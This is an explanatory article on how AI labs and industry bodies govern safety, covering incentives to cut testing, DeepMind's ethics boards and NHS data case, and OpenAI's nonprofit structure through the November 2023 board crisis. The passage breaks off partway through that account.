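# How AI labs and industry bodies govern safety, ethics and research: DeepMind, OpenAI, the Partnership on AI and their peers

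## Who makes the rules for advanced AI, and five questions to ask of them

Governing advanced AI means deciding which systems to build, how to test them, when to release them and how much to tell the public. Governments make some of these decisions, but companies make most of them, because a handful of companies build nearly all of the most capable systems and few laws dealt with the subject until recently. The best known of these companies are Google, whose AI research unit is Google DeepMind; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each has its own rules on testing and release, and they and others have set up organisations to write shared rules.

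In this field, a lab is any organisation that trains advanced AI models, whether it is a company, part of a company, or a nonprofit that controls a company. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

### Why companies lead

The ideas behind today's systems first appeared in universities, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but universities no longer build the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6%. Universities made one on their own and five jointly with companies. The count uses a list from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models by hand if they advanced the state of the art, have historical significance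 or attracted many citations. The list is not exhaustive, and the totals vary between versions of the report. The full chapter lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, while its web summary, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, gives 59. Industry's share is above 90% in both.

Computing is the largest part of the explanation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Much of such spending goes on trial and error. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of it paid for the final training of models that OpenAI released. So a university that could pay for one large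 training run, which is unlikely, would still lack the experiments that labs use to decide what to train. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do the training) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Follower labs can spend far less than leading ones. Denain and Wu put a year of research computing at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, two Chinese developers. Those sums are still too high for a computer science department, but they are low enough that rules binding only the richest labs will miss some capable ones.

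Data and pay also favor industry over universities. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that recent advances depend increasingly on proprietary data that universities cannot get on comparable terms. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Researchers who permanently left universities then published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. In 2021, the top 1% of earners in industry made $1.94 million, against $392,000 for the top 1% in universities (both in 2015 dollars). In an extreme case cited in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

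Universities still do AI research. Akcigit and colleagues found that companies' share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over roughly the same two decades. But universities no longer have the means to build the largest systems, and have therefore lost much of their ability to check what companies claim about them. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so an outsider who doubts a lab's safety results usually cannot repeat the work.

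### The kinds of organisation

AI labs differ in who has authority over their managers. An independent lab, such as Mistral in France, has no parent company, and its board answers to its own investors. Google DeepMind is part of a larger company, which sets its budget and can overrule its managers. At OpenAI, a charity's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, an arrangement called nonprofit control.

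A public benefit corporation, which can be part of any of these structures, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The form guarantees less than its name suggests, because the directors do the weighing themselves, shareholders normally elect the directors, and under the law of Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the result. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is the company under OpenAI's charity.

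Other organisations bring labs together. In a multi-stakeholder body, companies share control with charities, universities and campaign groups; the Partnership on AI is the main example. An industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, has only companies as members and usually only people from companies on its board. A self-regulatory organisation is also run and funded by its industry, but it can set rules for its members and enforce them. In finance it does so under a government regulator. AI does not have one yet. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with other large labs on a standards body, and *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that its model was the organisation that oversees US brokers. Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported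 a name for it.

The dates below run from DeepMind's founding to a UN meeting on responsible AI. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes that meeting as groundwork for a larger dialogue in May 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind starts in London |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| December 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit |
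| September 2016 | The Partnership on AI launches |
| March 2019 | OpenAI creates a company beneath the nonprofit |
| July 2019 | Microsoft makes its first investment in OpenAI |
| 2021 | Anthropic starts |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House; the Frontier Model Forum launches |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, who returns within a week |
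| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments in Seoul |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's company becomes a public benefit corporation |
| January 2026 | California's law on frontier AI transparency takes effect |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirms work on a standards body |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| November 2026 | Ten companies and six governments back the Paris call for AI safety and security |
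| 15 December 2026 | The UN General Assembly's informal meeting (scheduled) |

### Why rivals might want common rules

Most companies have reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that these pressures are all weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, regulators struggle to do so, and the developer may be overconfident. Much of the possible harm would also fall on people who neither make the system nor buy it. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but regulation and liability hold them to a minimum level of safety work that AI developers do not yet have to meet.

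When AI labs are racing and coming first is worth more than coming second, a lab can improve its chances by cutting back on testing, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been anyway, but their products are riskier. Economists call this a collective action problem. All the labs would be better off if none of them cut testing, but each expects to do better by cutting its own.

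Suppose labs A and B are close rivals. Each has promised thorough safety tests before release, but neither can see whether the other is keeping its word. The figures, invented to illustrate the trap, are each lab's expected gain, with A's first.

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A skips the tests | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A gets 8 by testing and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 3 by skipping. A does better by skipping in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 3 each, when they would have got 8 each if both had tested.

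Askell and colleagues give a general rule for when keeping the promise pays. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will test. A should test if

8*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 3. No probability is that high. With these payoffs, trust alone cannot save the promise.

A penalty can change A's choice. If any lab that skips testing loses an amount *F*, the condition for A to test becomes *p* > 3 − *F*. With a penalty of 2, A still skips. At 2.5, A tests if it thinks B is more likely than not to test. Above 3, A tests whatever it expects of B. The effect also depends on the chance that a breach is detected. A penalty of 4 with a 50% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 2, which is too little, but a 90% chance raises it to 3.6, which is enough.

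Checking helps even where nobody can impose a fine. Suppose B intends to test, but will drop its own tests if it catches A cheating in time. If caught, A gets 3 instead of 10. If B catches A with probability *v*, cheating brings A an average of 10 − 7*v*, which is less than the 8 it gets for honesty once *v* exceeds two-sevenths, or about 29%. So inspection doesn't have to be very good, as long as the other side will respond to what it finds. Repetition works in a similar way, because a lab that cheats in one round can lose its rival's cooperation in the next. Askell and colleagues consider repeated races easier to solve than single ones for this reason.

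They list five conditions that favour cooperation, each of which changes a value in the example. High trust raises *p*. Shared upside raises the 8, low exposure raises the 0 that an honest lab gets when its rival cheats, and low advantage reduces the 10 that tempts a lab to cheat. Shared downside lowers the 3 that each lab gets if both skip. They describe a problem with this last condition in their notes. If joint skipping brought disaster, say −5 each, A would test when it expected B to skip, but would still skip when it expected B to test. Each lab would then hope that the other would be careful, and more trust would make matters worse.

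The argument depends on an advantage to moving first, which Askell and colleagues concede may not exist in AI because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. Real labs also vary in how thoroughly they test, and can cut safety work without meaning to. A more important limit for governance is that the table leaves out the public. Two labs could both be content with their 8 while other people bore risks that neither lab had to pay for.

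### The case against rules by the companies

Agreements between rivals can harm customers. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but customers gain from it, so competition law forbids the companies to end it by agreement. Safety rules could do similar damage less obviously, because established labs can set the standard at whatever they already do. A company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing can easily afford a large team of specialist testers, but a duty to keep one might put a start-up out of business. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop that already benefits large companies, in which computing produces better models, better models bring customers, and the revenue buys more computing. An expensive safety standard would make it even harder for newcomers to compete.

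The other worry is that private rules take the place of law. Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, acknowledge that industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government regulation. The results of self-regulation vary a good deal. The US chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, has a weaker reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Askell and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the nuclear institute's agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real sanctions. Two cases do not prove much, but they are consistent with the arithmetic above.

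Companies have serious arguments for regulating themselves. Regulators know less about the systems than the developers do, a company can move to another country, and clumsy rules can discourage useful work or even add to the danger. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as a path towards self-regulation, though he thought it left questions open. US federal policy has mostly taken this voluntary approach. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the rules, notes that bills in Congress to require audits and incident reports have not become law. Several states have gone further. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes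 effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026 its governor released recommendations that the state set the baseline standards itself, require independent testing and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper arguing for cooperation, was among the experts who advised on them. Her role is compatible with that paper, which counted legal penalties among the incentives that make cooperation work. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them help design the tests, but a poor reason to let them decide whether they have passed.

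### Five questions

A promise is worth more when someone independent of the company can check it and act on a breach. Five questions help show whether this is true of the promises made by any lab or industry body.

1. Who appoints the people who decide, and who can remove them? A director whom the chief executive can push out is in a weak position to refuse him a release.

2. Who pays? A body that lives on its members' fees can lose income by displeasing them. Inside a lab, the equivalent is an investor or partner whose money the next model depends on.

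3. Who can stop a release? Many committees can advise, and far fewer can say no. Governments sometimes can. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Biometric Update reports. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

4. What is public? A lab may publish its rules and keep the test results to itself, in which case outsiders know what it promised and have no means of telling whether it delivered.

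5. What follows a breach? The answer is often missing from the document. Companies that signed the Paris call in November 2026 agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce this, and Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed.

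## DeepMind inside Google: ethics boards, review panels and the attempt at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation in the Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis had cash in hand and planned to fund research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power. He spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give DeepMind both and let it keep control of its own work.

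In the years that followed, DeepMind and Google tried an ethics board, a panel of outside reviewers, an ethics research unit and a plan for legal separation. The health work is documented in published contracts, a regulator's ruling and two long reviews, but almost everything public about the ethics board and the separation plan comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Most of Hodson's 25 sources, who included current and former employees and investors, spoke anonymously, and Hassabis refused to give an interview.

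### The ethics board of 2014

According to Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, a conversation about Hassabis, two conditions of the sale were that Google would not use DeepMind's AI for military purposes and that an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership would oversee the technology.

A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the contract behind the committee was an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted and the two sides had signed in the year before the purchase. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, under the control of an Ethics Board, and Google could not take over the intellectual property on its own. The same person thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source, close to both companies, said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would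 not answer questions about the agreement, but said ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

If this account is right, the board had a strong power that it might never use. AGI did not exist in 2014 and has no agreed test, so someone would have had to declare that DeepMind had built it before the board's authority began. Hodson does not say who. As his source described it, the agreement also did not cover products that fell short of AGI, such as a hospital app. Because the board included the three founders, it might protect DeepMind from Google but was a much weaker check on DeepMind itself.

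The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, according to *Deep Mind* (2018), a blog's copy of a Guardian article. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed. They would not say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. Three years after the sale, the Guardian was still asking *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

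The New York Times reported in December 2023 that the board had met in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, and that it never met again. This is hard to reconcile with Hodson's account of a board that still held legal control in 2019. They could both be true, since a contract can stay in force even if the board it creates doesn't meet.

### The Royal Free's patient records

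DeepMind's work in hospitals is much better documented. It began in July 2015, after clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, approached the company about acute kidney injury. This sudden damage to the kidneys affects 13 to 18% of people admitted to hospital. It has few early symptoms, so doctors detect it mainly from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear quickly. The results could sit on an office computer for hours or days before anyone acted on them.

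DeepMind built an app called Streams to shorten that delay. It took the alerts from NHS England's standard algorithm, which looks for signs of kidney injury in a patient's test results, and sent them to a clinician's phone along with the patient's earlier conditions. The app did not use AI, although DeepMind hoped to add it later.

To test Streams, the Royal Free sent DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, covering five years, in October and November 2015. The hospital's agreement dated from 30 September and was with Google UK Limited, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. Neither side made much effort to tell patients. Most people found out from a New Scientist story in April 2016, also by Hodson. The criticism that followed led the hospital and DeepMind to sign a new, more detailed contract that November.

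Data protection law distinguishes between a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data and carries most of the legal duties, and a data processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, treated the Royal Free hospital as the controller and DeepMind as the processor. It therefore ruled against the hospital alone on 3 July 2017, in a decision announced in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). The hospital had broken the Data Protection Act. It had not adequately told patients that a test would use their records, and they could not reasonably have expected it. The hospital fell short on at least four of the act's eight principles, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017).

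Hospitals routinely share records with the people treating a patient. Testing software is a different purpose, and the ICO was not satisfied that the hospital had a legal basis for it. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, had reached the same view.

The ICO could fine organisations up to £500,000, but it instead asked the Royal Free to sign an undertaking, a formal promise that does not rest on any statutory power. The hospital had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how future trials would respect patients' confidentiality, assess the effects on privacy and commission an outside audit that the ICO could publish. Streams could keep using the data in the meantime, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*.

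DeepMind agreed to the audit too. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, the company said it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. It also said it had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and given too little thought to patients and the public. It called its failure to publicise the work in 2015 a mistake.

Two years later the regulator closed the case. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reported that the hospital had done everything required of it and had shown that clinical testing did need large volumes of data to keep patients safe. That answers part of the original criticism, because nobody can know in advance which patients will develop a kidney injury. The ICO disagreed with the audit about the duty of confidence that doctors owe patients under common law. The auditors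 had judged whether the hospital met that duty by looking at the clinician's conscience, but the ICO thought they should have looked at the patient's expectations. It had no authority over common law, however, and could only promise to work on better guidance.

### The Independent Reviewers

DeepMind had already appointed its own reviewers for its health division, DeepMind Health. It announced the panel of nine outsiders when it launched the division in February 2016. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, was the chair. The other members were Mike Bracken, who had run the government's digital service; Martin Bromiley; Elisabeth Buggins; Eileen Burbidge; Richard Horton, editor of the leading medical journal The Lancet; Donal O'Donoghue; Matthew Taylor; and John Tooke.

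The first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) sets out the panel's terms. DeepMind chose the members, and Suleyman, who led the health work, wrote that he had known none of them beforehand and had wanted people who would "yell at us". They signed no secrecy agreement, a decision that had to be explained to the company's lawyers, and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda and were obliged only to publish an annual report. They were unpaid, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’*, though DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts and did not ask to approve its choices.

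These were unusually open terms for a company to offer its critics. The panel's budget was small for the job, at about 0.025% of the £200 million that Hodson says DeepMind spent on staff in 2017, though Suleyman offered to increase it if the reviewers needed more. The larger weakness was that the reviewers could criticise a project but not stop it.

The panel's first report came out two days after the ICO's ruling. The panel had hired Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, to assess whether DeepMind was a controller or a processor of the patient records, whether it had broken data protection law or breached confidence, and whether it had redacted the right parts of its contracts. He found that DeepMind had acted only as a processor and had not broken its agreements with the hospital, and he saw no evidence of a breach of confidence. But he thought DeepMind had done too little to calm fears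 that Google would combine the records with its other data, which the contracts forbade.

The ICO took the same view of DeepMind's role, so Wainman was probably right on the law. The result was still unsatisfying, because the panel did not address a question a patient might reasonably have asked, which was whether DeepMind should have accepted 1.6 million identifiable records for a test even if the hospital was willing to send them. The panel said that any problem over testing was legally a matter for the Royal Free, which it had no authority to review, and declined to comment further.

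medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, was scathing. The reviewers had called for a way to test new systems without exposing confidential records. medConfidential replied that such methods already existed, that a supplier to the Royal Free offered one, and that DeepMind had not used any of them. The panel's own findings give this complaint some support. It praised DeepMind for having since built a large set of simulated patient records to use in testing.

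The panel did better where it could bring in specialists. First Base Technologies, a security firm, spent two weeks examining DeepMind's data centre, app and software, and found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity. For the clinical projects, the panel asked the medical royal colleges to suggest reviewers. The reviewers were positive about the technology, but thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce a new way of working in a hospital. Streams, for example, relied on a dedicated kidney team at the Royal Free, and an ordinary district hospital would probably not have one.

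Bracken resigned in December 2017. Several people familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give its members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Huppert defended the panel, arguing that freedom to speak made it more radical than the board Bracken wanted. Non-executive directors can vote on what a company does, but they owe duties to the company and normally have to keep its secrets. The reviewers could speak publicly but could not vote, and they would have benefited from having both powers.

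In June 2018 the eight remaining reviewers published a second report, which set out 12 principles for health technology companies (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year. Some went well beyond privacy. For instance, a company should not extract excessive profits from public services or lock hospitals into systems they could not leave. The reviewers also pressed DeepMind to explain how it expected to make money. They could imagine it losing money in Britain and earning it abroad, or existing to promote Google's parent company, Alphabet, or to bring customers to Google's cloud services.

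The panel's hardest question was about ownership. Huppert told BloombergQuint that Suleyman had offered assurances about DeepMind's independence from Alphabet and Google (*Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, 2018). The panel asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. The law and the contracts would still apply, but some of DeepMind's promises went further than either. The panel urged it to find a way to make these promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owner. In its reply, DeepMind (2018) welcomed the "robust challenges" and said it would work on the recommendations over the coming months.

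In November 2018 Google created a health division, and within days it emerged that DeepMind Health would join it. Hodson reported that, according to freedom of information requests, the partner hospitals had received three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data with Google accounts, products or services, but Streams was about to become a Google service.

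DeepMind said that it made sense to combine the two efforts and give them more resources. It added that no hospital's contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use Streams data in other products. In 2019 the ICO also reminded hospitals that they would need proper legal documents before any transfer. These contractual and legal protections survived the move, but the panel, which had no basis in contract or law, ended without publishing a third report. DeepMind said that it had designed the panel for a British unit and that the arrangement was unlikely to suit a global one.

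### An ethics unit and a nine-day council

While the panel was at work, DeepMind launched a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017 to study the broader effects of new technology on society, as *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) reported. Its outside advisers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written an influential book on the dangers of highly capable AI, and James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey. The unit could influence people through its publications, but DeepMind did not announce that it would have any power over Google's products or DeepMind's own.

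Google separately tried to set up a source of outside advice, which failed almost at once. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included academics, a former US diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

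One member withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment, citing her views on transgender people and immigration. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had not yet met. It said the group could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Neither body could have blocked a product, but the health panel lasted almost three years. One reason may be that it had a narrow subject and something concrete to inspect. Its reviewers could read a contract or send a tester into a data centre, and readers could judge the results for themselves. Google's council was supposed to discuss all of Google's AI in four meetings. It had no findings to point to when staff objected to its members, so the argument centred on who was on it.

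### The end of the independence talks

DeepMind's leaders had meanwhile been asking Google for much stronger oversight than advisers could provide. *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* describes Project Mario, Hassabis's secret effort between 2016 and 2019 to press Google's leaders for an independent board to oversee safety. The Wall Street Journal published an account in May 2021, which Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes. The founders had considered several ideas, including a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. One version was called a "global interest company", according to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024).

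Hassabis had some bargaining power. Hodson found that DeepMind's researchers were often more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and could easily have gone to a rival. DeepMind's successes also brought Google good publicity, most famously when its AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who was then running Alphabet, sympathised with DeepMind's aims. But by the end of 2019 Page had stepped down, and Suleyman was leaving for a policy job at Google.

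Google had the financial advantage. In 2017, DeepMind lost £282 million and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. An independent DeepMind would have needed a new source of funds, or a parent company willing to cover such losses for technology it did not control. The founders also had a financial reason to stay. One source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with their full payment from the sale.

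According to people who spoke to the Journal, Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. If the anonymous accounts of the 2014 deal are accurate, this was close to a reversal, because the original board was supposed to be separate from Google's leadership.

The talks may also have failed because nonprofit control is hard to arrange for a company that already has an owner. The owner has to give up something it has paid for. OpenAI's founders avoided that problem by starting with a nonprofit, though they ran into others.

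### Since the merger

In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) wrote in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that the aim was to "significantly accelerate" progress and stop Google from falling behind. The merged unit builds Google's main AI models, so it has a much weaker case for legal separation than DeepMind had as a research company in London.

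Google DeepMind has since relied on internal committees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams behind them. When the company described the council publicly, its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. An AGI Safety Council led by Legg worked alongside the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, to address extreme risks from more powerful future systems. People inside a lab can spot problems earlier and understand them better than a panel that reports once a year, but the chairs of both councils worked for the company whose projects they reviewed.

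A council that reviews projects against Google's principles can only be as strict as those principles, which Google can rewrite. Google first published them in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. They included a list of uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything that went against international law and human rights. Google said at the time that it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

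On 4 February 2025 Google removed that list. In the new version, Google promised human oversight, testing and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but ruled out no category of use in advance. In a joint post, Hassabis and Manyika, by then a senior Google executive, cited a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead, and said that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. There is a serious case for such work, since a democratic government may have good reasons to want the best available systems for its defence, and a ban by one supplier could simply send the work to another. But this does not explain why Google dropped the whole list, including the item on surveillance, when it could have written an exception for defence.

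The change also affected what people believed about DeepMind. *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* reports that Google agreed in 2014 to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. If so, the promise was in a private agreement that outsiders could not read or enforce. Google dropped its public 2018 pledge without needing anyone's permission.

Staff had started to object before Google removed its weapons pledge. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the unit, signed a letter asking it to end military access to its technology and set up a new body to prevent such use in future. Time magazine reported the letter that August. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of the London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over the pledge's removal and Google's ties to the Israeli military. A recognised union can negotiate over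 pay and conditions and can make a dispute expensive. It would have no formal say in which customers Google serves, although staff who are hard to replace have some influence with or without a union.

The most recent change came in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He said he wanted time to focus on the big picture as AGI came closer. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Axios noted that the move followed a wave of employee pushback and several prominent departures, but did not say what the employees had objected to. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, and that they had to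 work with "absolute intention and velocity".

A company's chairman normally leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Here the head of the unit answers to Pichai, so Hassabis will depend on persuasion, and he has more standing for that than almost anyone else at Google. But the person who negotiated with Google for DeepMind's independence no longer runs it day to day.

Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a company called Discovery Loop with several colleagues. It is a public benefit corporation, and Dean told the New York Times that it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. Google will be one of its investors and supply its cloud computing.

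## OpenAI: a nonprofit board in charge of a company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several colleagues announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, partly as a counterweight to Google. A charity's directors must pursue its stated purpose and have no shareholders to satisfy. OpenAI has since changed its legal structure twice to raise money. It kept the charity's board in charge both times, although its initial proposal for the second change would have ended the board's control.

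### A charity and its Charter

In the first structure, authority ran in a single line:

Nonprofit board → managers → staff

The directors chose their own successors, and nobody could own a share of the lab. Its backers said they had committed $1 billion but gave far less. Musk contributed $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He left the board in 2018. He had proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused.

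In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and declared that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised, very unusually for a company in a race, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

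The promise addresses the incentive to cut testing, since a lab that would join the winner has less to lose by coming second. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it can always conclude that none is. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to keep OpenAI tied to its charitable mission, notes that the promise is still on OpenAI's website and that the company has given little indication of how it now views the commitment. Altman said in a recent interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even roughly right, some rivals are probably within two years of AGI too, so OpenAI ought to be able to say which of them, if any, it would help.

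### The capped-profit company

Donations could not pay for the computing that OpenAI wanted. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investment, and put the charity in charge of it:

Nonprofit board → a managing company owned by the nonprofit → the capped-profit company → staff

Investors and employees could hold rights to the company's profits but could not vote for directors. Only a minority of the directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

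OpenAI also limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later ones. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. For an investor who put in $10 million, the most it could ever receive was therefore $1 billion:

| Investor's share of profits before the cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
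|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

Investors hardly ever make 100 times their money, so in an ordinary success the cap would not have reduced their returns or sent any money to the nonprofit. It was meant for a case where AGI produced so much wealth that its owners would otherwise hold a large part of the economy. OpenAI later loosened the cap. According to press reports in 2023, it was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

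### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its chief executive; Sutskever, its chief scientist; and Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

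On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him. In a public statement, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

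On Saturday, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not fired Altman over malfeasance or anything related to the company's finances, safety or security. This left employees with a serious accusation against Altman but no example of what he had done.

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

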